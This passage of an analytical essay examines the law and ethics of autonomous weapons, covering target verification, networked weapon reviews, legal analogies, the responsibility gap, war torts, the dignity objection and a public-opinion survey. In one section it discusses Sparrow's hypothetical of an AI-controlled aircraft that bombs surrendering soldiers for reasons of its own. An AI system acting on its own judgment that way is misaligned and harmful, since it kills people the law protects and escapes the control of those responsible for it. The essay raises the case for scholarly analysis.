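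Sari counts at least five meanings of "identify" in these debates, from detecting an object to classifying it legally as a military target. Listing three verbs, "identify", "select" and "engage", also creates a loophole, because a system that lacks any one of these functions falls outside the description. If "selecting" means giving final approval, a system falls outside the description even when an officer approves everything the software proposes. Sari would therefore return to "select and engage", with "select" covering the whole process.

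That wording would settle some arguments about the verbs, but it wouldn't fully close the loophole. The text also requires that the system act without human intervention, and even a careless approval is an intervention. Closing it would require a standard for how much the person giving approval has to know.

### Can a commander verify a target that nobody has found?

The meaning of "select" matters because attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the information describes. The commander of the launcher drone can decide before launch that enemy launchers are lawful targets, but that decision doesn't establish whether a particular object on the road is a launcher or a lorry.

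Sari argues that the duty concerns the particular object being attacked. International courts have also looked at specific incidents. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, appeal judges refused to accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful. If software finds the object after launch, the commander cannot have finished verifying it at launch. Nor can anyone weigh the harm to civilians near a target, such as a launcher, before knowing where the target is.

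Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The drone can send its data to a person, which slows the attack. The software can make the assessment itself, but current systems cannot assess proportionality well. Or the drone can break off the attack whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians, which makes the drone much less useful.

The ICRC, as Sari describes its position, holds instead that people must make the legal assessments themselves when they activate the weapon, for every strike it might carry out across the whole area and period of its use. Sari thinks this would mean that no autonomous weapon could ever be used lawfully, a conclusion the ICRC itself doesn't accept. The treaty places the duty on people, but in Sari's reading it doesn't forbid them to use a machine to carry out parts of it. They must still check a target themselves if that is feasible and would be more reliable,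 other things being equal.

Both views would probably allow the drone to fly over an empty desert, because a commander can rule out nearly every unlawful strike in advance. They differ more over farmland, where Sari would let the drone fly if its software could verify targets well enough, while the ICRC would want the commander to answer the legal questions before launch. Software accurate enough to meet Sari's condition may not exist yet, so for now the two views differ less in practice than in theory.

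Nobody laying a mine in 2026 can verify who will step on it in 2030, so the problem of verifying targets is not unique to AI. Mines share it with weapons that search for their targets, while a crew firing a missile at a chosen ship can check the ship first.

### When the weapon is a network

In the examples so far, a weapon is one object, but the GGE's text describes a "combination" of weapons and other components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari explains in EJIL: Talk! that this phrase excluded components such as a military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording makes it less clear which components are part of the weapon.

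The Chair told delegates that the new phrase conveys the same meaning. Sari doubts this. Engineers normally design integrated parts to work together, whereas a camera, an analysis program and a launcher may operate together for a single attack. The word "capable" widens the description further, because, read literally, it could cover a sensor that is able to contribute to an attack but never has. States party to Additional Protocol I might then have to review such equipment as part of a weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether the GGE intended this.

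Such a review could be very large. With 20 sensors, 5 analysis programs and 10 launchers, there are 1,000 ways to combine one of each. Testing each component separately would not show how the components behave together. For example, one program might process another program's uncertain label as certain.

Weapons were already networked in 2003, when several Patriot units shared reports and the first available launcher shot down an F/A-18. But those units belonged to one system that engineers had designed as a whole. If software combines the parts differently for each attack, a commander may have no test results for the combination used.

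### Weapon, soldier, child or dog?

Lawyers often deal with a new technology by comparing it to something the law already covers. Crootof tests four comparisons for autonomous weapons and finds that each would lead to different rules.

| Treated as | What would follow for the launcher drone | Where the comparison misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Lawful if people can use it lawfully | Understates how independently it acts |
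| A combatant | Must distinguish civilians by itself and answer for its acts | It has no common sense, and punishment means nothing to it |
| A child soldier | Using it at all would be a crime | The ban exists to protect children |
| An animal | Almost no specific rules | An army can rewrite software or take full control of it |

If the drone were treated as a *weapon*, it would have to pass the three tests that US legal reviewers apply, and it must not be likely to cause severe and lasting environmental damage. Crootof calls this a "low bar", and today's autonomous weapons pass partly because armies use them in predictable surroundings or with people choosing the targets. But reviewers assume that a weapon stays the same until somebody modifies it. A weapon that learned in the field could gradually become one that no lawyer had reviewed. Crootof suggests short deployments, regular checks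 and resets, or a ban on such learning in targeting functions.

If the drone were a *combatant*, it would have to meet the legal standard for a soldier, and it would fail because it can't reliably distinguish civilians from lawful targets by itself. Whether the same drone is lawful can therefore depend on what it is compared to. The law governs soldiers by training and punishing them, and neither works on a drone. Software has only what its code and data supply, so it lacks the common sense that a trained soldier brings to situations the instructor never mentioned.

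Both sides of the debate compare autonomous weapons sometimes to soldiers and sometimes to other weapons. Supporters of a ban compare them to soldiers when arguing that machines cannot show mercy, and to other weapons when arguing that a ban could work, as the ban on blinding lasers has. Opponents compare them to soldiers when arguing that machines don't get tired or want revenge, and to other weapons when arguing that people can use them lawfully. Crootof admits doing the same in earlier work.

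Child soldiers resemble autonomous weapons in that they act independently and may not understand what they do. Recruiting child soldiers is a war crime, but this is not a reason to ban autonomous drones, because states banned the practice to protect children from the horrors of war, and drones don't need that protection.

Crootof thinks animals are in many ways the best comparison. During the Second World War, Soviet trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. They used Soviet tanks for the training, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol. On the battlefield, the dogs went for the familiar smell of the Soviet tanks. An image-recognition system trained on the wrong pictures can fail in much the same way. The comparison helps explain the risk but gives lawyers little to apply. Crootof found only one mention of animals in armed conflict in humanitarian treaties,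 a ban on attaching booby-traps to them or their carcasses.

Crootof concludes that states need new law to supplement the old. Her argument is convincing for weapons that learn in the field, which existing reviews don't fit. It is less convincing as proof that the drone isn't a weapon. Some weapons can need extra rules and still be weapons, and Crootof accepts that existing weapons law can handle most autonomous weapons now in use. Her objection to the comparison with soldiers is harder to answer, because an army can switch a drone, but not a soldier, to a mode in which a person picks every target.

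Some lawyers expect the gap to widen. Crootof quotes Alan Schuller, who predicted in 2017 that AI would probably produce weapons "different in kind" from existing ones. But the former US military lawyer Charles Dunlap has long argued that strict compliance with the existing law of war protects people better than special rules for every new technology.

### Different enough for different rules?

Weapons can differ only by degree and still need separate rules. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, for example, limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may remain dangerous. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. How long a mine lasts is a difference of degree, but states set limits on it because a mine that lasts for years kills more civilians than one that lasts for weeks.

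A sceptic can reply that the general duty to take precautions already adjusts to the risk, requiring more care for a six-hour search than for a half-hour one without a special rule. That works well when one commander can see and control the danger. It works less well for an error shared by thousands of drones, because no single commander sees enough flights to discover it. Somebody has to collect reports from all units and be able to ground every drone with that version of the software.

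The four arguments support different rules. Unknown targets are a reason to limit the area and time in which a weapon operates. Targeting criteria that nobody wrote are a reason to test the weapon and review it again after updates. Repeated errors are a reason to share reports of them. The ability to start many attacks is a reason to cap their number and, when a system produces target lists, to have enough people to review them.

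These rules don't have to mention AI. A rule for "AI weapons" would restrict a drone that only follows the tank its pilot chose, but would not cover Harpy. Rules based on what a weapon does may also last longer, which matters because Sari expects today's regulatory frameworks to become outdated quickly.

How strict the rules should be depends partly on facts that armies could measure, such as how often the software makes mistakes outside its test conditions. If a weapon that searches for its own targets proved more accurate than artillery in the same place, the case for strictly limiting the area it searches would weaken, though an error shared by every weapon running the same software could still do great damage.

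The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Measurement alone cannot settle whether such a ban is justified. Software that looks for people may work in much the same way as software that looks for launchers. If errors in recognising people became rare, the case for banning only weapons that target people would depend more heavily on a moral reason for treating people differently as targets.

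## Who is responsible, and does killing by machine choice violate dignity?

Two objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on how often the software makes mistakes. The first is that when such a weapon does something that would be a crime if a soldier did it, nobody can fairly be blamed. The second is that letting a machine choose a person to kill wrongs that person, even if the killing is legal.

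### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the first objection its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't mistaken them for fighters. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly stand trial for what the aircraft did:

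1. People can fight a war justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, because they neither control nor predict what an autonomous machine will choose.
3. The commander cannot, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it does.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

An army could simply declare the commander responsible, but Sparrow thinks that would be unfair to the officer.

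The launcher drone is a more ordinary test case. Suppose it mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for launchers, and that testers measured this rate and lawyers accepted it. The commander checks new images, then sends the drone over a quiet road for 30 minutes in dry weather. Six civilian vehicles pass. One is a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes, which look like launch tubes from above, and the drone kills the family in the cab. Nobody had thought to test such a load or had a particular reason to.

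Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. First, if they told the army that the weapon sometimes hits the wrong target, the army took over that risk. Second, if a machine learns from experience, blaming its makers is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The first reason is enough to excuse the engineers here. But if they had known that local farmers carry pipes this way and had still left such lorries out of the tests, they would be guilty of ordinary negligence.

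*The machine.* Sparrow holds that something can be punished only if it can suffer and if we would owe it recompense should it turn out to be innocent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The drone destroyed itself in the attack. The army can retrain the software in its other drones, but that would be a repair rather than a punishment. Armies would gain little from a machine that could suffer, because they would have to care about losing it as they care about losing a soldier.

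The commander's responsibility is the hardest to settle. An artillery officer accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and answers for the decision to fire. Sparrow agrees that commanders who use existing autonomous weapons are responsible in the same way. He thinks the comparison fails only once a machine really chooses its own targets. Such a machine would resemble a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to control but doesn't understand enough to take the blame.

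The launcher drone has no aims of its own. It compared a picture with a threshold people had set. The commander didn't know about the pipes, but did know that the flight had about a 3% chance of hitting some civilian vehicle, and can be held responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow's later article *Robots and Respect* distinguishes a minimal sense of autonomy, in which a weapon does something significant without direct human oversight, from the strongest sense, in which it is a moral agent with free will. Military definitions are close to the minimal sense. The 2007 argument depends on a weapon having much more autonomy than that, so it doesn't show that using the launcher drone is wrong.

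*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. A critic of Sparrow can argue that a machine either makes real decisions and is responsible for them, or does not and leaves the responsibility with people. The example of child soldiers is a good answer, because children make real decisions without being fully responsible for them, though whether any software is in that position is a separate question.

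### How often must somebody be to blame?

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He writes that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen and objects only to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible, so a single blameless accident with a lorry is weak evidence against the premise.

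Suppose the army makes 1,000 such flights. About 6,000 civilian vehicles pass, and the drones wrongly attack about 30 of them. Each commander took a 3% risk, but the minister who approved all the flights could be practically certain that civilians would die. Although nobody chose to kill this particular family, someone did decide that destroying the launchers justified about 30 wrong attacks. The relatives can demand the reasons for that decision, and may well find them inadequate.

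In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke likewise looks for responsibility in the whole chain of command. This fits the example, where a minister, testers, lawyers and a commander each accepted part of the risk. But if each part is small, everyone may feel excused, so the army would have to record who accepted which risk.

Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015) that somebody accept responsibility in advance, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. A general could agree to answer for whatever the drones do, much as a minister may resign over a subordinate's mistake. This would give relatives of the dead someone to question, but it can't make the general guilty, because volunteering for punishment doesn't make a person deserve it.

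Putting an operator in the loop would not necessarily help. Sparrow expected a version of the problem to arise whenever people rely on an AI to identify what is in front of them. If an operator had ten seconds to approve the attack on the lorry and saw only the label "launcher", it would be convenient but hardly fair to blame the operator. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that it is unethical to design a system that leaves people without the time or information to decide responsibly. On that view, the designers and whoever bought the system would bear some of the blame.

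### Four kinds of responsibility

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for four things.

| Kind | What it requires | The lorry case | Does a gap remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | Usually intent or recklessness | Nobody is guilty | Yes, as after other accidents |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that a superior failed to prevent or punish | Does not apply | Yes, because a drone cannot commit a crime |
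| State responsibility | A breach of international law by the state | The state owes reparation if the attack was unlawful | In enforcement, and after lawful mistakes |
| Moral blame | A bad choice that somebody could have avoided | Nobody deserves blame for the deaths, but people must justify the risk | For blame, but not for the duty to answer |

**Criminal guilt.** Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) stresses that to convict a commander or programmer, the prosecution must show intent, knowledge or recklessness as well as a contribution to the death. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, quotes an ICRC commentary that describes a reckless person as one who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". Taken literally, that would cover the commander's 3% risk and most artillery fire. Crootof's own account is narrower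 and requires the person to have foreseen a reasonable likelihood of harm to civilians. A commander who launched in rain, knowing that the rain made a wrong attack more likely than not, could plausibly be guilty.

Careless people are harder to hold criminally responsible. A commander who never read the warning about rain was negligent, but negligence is not normally enough for a war crime. National law sometimes goes further. Crootof notes that the Netherlands and Azerbaijan allow prosecution for war crimes committed negligently, and that American military law punishes some negligent killings.

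Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for fully autonomous weapons. It values personal accountability because punishment can deter others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned, and helps avoid collective blame. These are good reasons to pursue the reckless commander, but they don't justify convicting someone for the lorry, because punishing an innocent officer would serve none of these aims honestly.

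**Command responsibility** makes superiors liable when they knew or had reason to know of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Crootof explains that this doesn't fit weapons, which cannot commit a chargeable offence or be punished by a commander. It is also unclear what would count as a warning. In a passage Crootof quotes, Human Rights Watch asks whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. It should if the robots run identical software, because they probably share the fault. A commander who hears about the lorry and sends another drone over the same farms can no longer call the next death unforeseeable. The charge would then be the commander's own recklessness, which requires no guilty subordinate.

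Some lawyers would extend the doctrine. Geoffrey Corn proposes "procurement responsibility" for officials who buy a weapon whose failures they could have foreseen. Crootof replies that all such proposals would in effect make negligence a war crime. She argues that fatal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander would become a criminal, and prosecutions would look political. This objection is serious against a general rule but weaker against a narrow offence that officials can easily avoid, such as approving a weapon after ignoring its test results.

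**State responsibility** does not require a guilty individual. Crootof argues that a weapon's actions are attributable to the state that uses it, whether the weapon is compared to a rifle or a soldier. A state that breaks the law of war owes full reparation, which may include compensation or an apology. This duty is hard to enforce. By April 2016, only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them.

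In the lorry case, if everybody took all feasible precautions and made an honest mistake, the state may argue that it broke no law and owes nothing. Crootof (2022), in a later article also titled *War Torts*, calls this an accountability gap built into the law of armed conflict, because nobody is liable for lawful acts that unintentionally harm civilians. The same gap can arise with older weapons, for example when a stray shell kills a family.

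### Making the state pay without proving fault

Crootof's remedy borrows from domestic tort law, which requires people who injure others to compensate them. A "war torts" system would make states pay for serious violations of the law of war, alongside criminal trials for anyone who acted wilfully. For autonomous weapons, Crootof wants strict liability, meaning victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. A special tribunal could hear the claims, and independent representatives could bring them for victims who lack the means. The state could still defend itself by showing that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

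Crootof supports strict liability mainly because victims could almost never prove which engineer or officer was careless. Strict liability also affects how often an army uses a weapon. Under a negligence rule, an army that takes reasonable care pays nothing, whether it makes 100 flights or 1,000. Under strict liability, suppose the army owes $2 million for each wrong attack, and each civilian vehicle it flies past adds a 0.5% chance of one. A flight past six vehicles then has an expected cost of $60,000, and a flight past one vehicle only $10,000. The army has a financial reason to choose the emptier road, or not to fly at all.

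States already make some payments of this kind. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting fault. It also paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Crootof thinks states might pay more readily if payment did not imply guilt. But states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, and few have entered into force.

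The 2016 version could also lead states to use artillery instead of drones, even where artillery kills more civilians, because they would have to pay for every wrong attack by a drone but not for a stray shell. The 2022 version avoids this by making states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war.

Money doesn't satisfy everything Sparrow asks for. A rich state could treat the payments as a running cost, and relatives who want somebody condemned would receive only money. But nobody deserves condemnation for the attack on the lorry, and compensation with a public explanation is probably the most the relatives could fairly receive.

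### The dignity argument

Suppose a drone's software correctly classifies a man as an enemy rifleman, and the drone kills him. The attack is lawful, and he dies much as he would from a soldier's bullet. According to the dignity argument, killing him this way still wrongs him.

In Asaro's version of the argument, nobody may delegate the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process. A person must make an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake every time. Asaro compares this with the right to due process in court, which includes the right to have people question whether a rule should apply to a particular case. He considers a computer an unacceptable replacement for judges even if it gave better verdicts. In 2012 Asaro also doubted that software could weigh conflicting interpretations of a rule. Language models now do this routinely, but the argument doesn't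 depend on that doubt, because Asaro separates what machines can do from what they ought to do.

Christof Heyns, formerly the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, focused more on the victim. He argued that when software reduces people to data, they lose the chance to appeal to the humanity of whoever is about to kill them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Symons's *Banning killer robots*, argues that algorithms would turn lives into numerical values and so reduce "civilians or soldiers" to objects. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* gives this as a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

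If killing people without considering them individually violates their dignity, then so does most artillery fire, a conclusion few people accept. A gunner who shells a wood doesn't consider the soldiers in it one by one, and they cannot appeal to anybody. The drone does single people out by classifying them, but it isn't obvious why that is worse than not distinguishing between them at all.

Anti-personnel mines fit the dignity argument better. A mine's victim receives even less consideration than the drone's, and Sparrow thinks these mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Supporters of the argument can therefore point to a weapon that most states have banned. But the comparison gives them only limited support, because the usual objection to mines is that they kill civilians for years after a war, which a drone that searches for half an hour does not do.

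Killings by human soldiers are a harder test for the dignity argument. A soldier who shoots a man out of hatred knows the man is human, and may be killing him for that reason. A soldier who fires in panic has not thought about the killing at all. Neither death seems more dignified than death by drone. Asaro could reply that these soldiers failed in a duty they were able to meet, and that a court can hold them to it, whereas a machine has no such duty. That difference is real, but it concerns who can answer for the killing, so here the dignity argument relies on the argument about responsibility.

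The remaining argument for the dignity objection is that a soldier can show mercy. A soldier who sees that an enemy rifleman is a frightened boy may hold fire even though the law allows the shot. Software could follow a rule to spare anyone who looks very young, but a person would have made that decision in advance. People can reasonably regret losing the soldier's mercy, but that loss has to be weighed against the benefit that removing the soldier also removes the chance of his cruelty.

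*Crimes of Dispassion* adds that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets. Routine and authorisation from above can weaken people's moral restraint, and the article argues that these weapons amplify both. This is partly a psychological claim that researchers could test, and it would apply equally to an officer who approves 180 names an hour.

### Would machines obey the law better?

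The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues for autonomous weapons by comparing them with human soldiers. In Asaro's account of the proposal, programmers would translate the law of war and the rules of engagement into constraints, and an "ethical governor" would block any action that violated them. A machine could also wait to be sure of its target, because it could be sacrificed where nobody would expect a soldier to give up their life. Jakob Kellenberger, then the ICRC's president, accepted in 2011 that a robot could be programmed to behave "more ethically and far more cautiously" than a person, but asked what would follow if nobody could make it do so reliably.

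Asaro replies that remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, which removes much of their fear, without giving the decision to software. He adds that if software can judge targets better than people, it can advise them. To justify autonomy, then, Arkin's side has to show that software alone does better than a calm, remote operator advised by the same software, not just better than a frightened soldier in a trench.

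Whether drones would kill fewer people unlawfully than soldiers do also depends on why soldiers kill unlawfully. Suppose soldiers in a campaign kill 100 people unlawfully: 30 in panic or revenge, 50 by mistake and 20 on unlawful orders. They refuse other unlawful orders that would have killed 10 more. Drones that don't kill in panic or revenge but carry out every order would kill 80 people unlawfully if their mistakes killed as many as the soldiers' did, and 130 if their mistakes killed twice as many. The governor might block the unlawful orders, but only if the army that gives them leaves it switched on.

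Useful evidence would therefore include the causes of unlawful killings, and trials with surrendering soldiers, wounded fighters and civilians whose role is unclear. The trials would also need to include unlawful orders and deliberate deception by an enemy. The ICRC's guidance shows how demanding it is to judge when civilians lose their protection. A civilian's act must be likely to cause a certain threshold of harm, cause it directly, and be meant to support one side against another. Even perfect recognition of rifles would not establish any of these conditions.

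Suppose the evidence did favour the machines, and villagers faced a 4-in-1,000 chance of wrongful death from soldiers but only 1 in 1,000 from drones. Insisting on human decisions for the sake of dignity would then mean three more wrongful deaths per 1,000 villagers, and most villagers would probably prefer the drones. The lawfully targeted rifleman gains nothing from the lower error rate, so his complaint about dignity remains, but it seems too weak to outweigh those three lives.

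### What people in nine countries think

Public opinion is relevant to this debate because of the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous weapons would probably violate the clause. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself, but anyone who appeals to public conscience should consider what the public thinks.

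Between late January and early March 2026, Jungherr and colleagues had the polling company Ipsos survey 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each set included decision support, use with a person in the loop, and full autonomy. The table gives the average ratings for four of the countries.

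| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal, support: analyse satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| Non-lethal, in the loop: recommend evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Non-lethal, autonomous: disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Lethal, support: identify targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Lethal, in the loop: suggest attacks during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
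| Lethal, autonomous: destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |

Lethality reduced support in all nine countries. In Britain, support was 0.41 points lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones with decision support, and 0.82 points lower with autonomous systems. Automation reduced support much more when the use was lethal. Moving from a person in the loop to full autonomy lowered British support by 0.23 points for non-lethal uses and 0.56 for lethal ones. In Italy, it made almost no difference to support for non-lethal uses but lowered support for lethal ones by 0.28 points.

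These comparisons do not come from an experiment, and tasks involving satellite images and evacuation routes differ in more than their level of automation. The last item also describes a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. In the four countries in the table, between 23% and 33% of respondents gave that item no rating.

The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, averaging between 6.1 and 6.2 in these four countries. Yet average support for the autonomous lethal system was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Perhaps many respondents hold the principle but make an exception for defence, or hadn't noticed the conflict. Belief in AI's general benefits predicted support for the autonomous lethal system about four times as strongly as moral objections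 to lethal autonomy predicted opposition.

The survey is therefore decent evidence of widespread unease about autonomous killing, but poor evidence of a settled public demand for a ban. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of war. Even a unanimous result could not decide the moral question, just as majority support for shooting prisoners would not make it right. If most people came to accept such weapons by 2030, that would not change the strength of the rifleman's claim to a human decision. Opinion surveys can show which principles people hold, and perhaps which ones they would give up under pressure.
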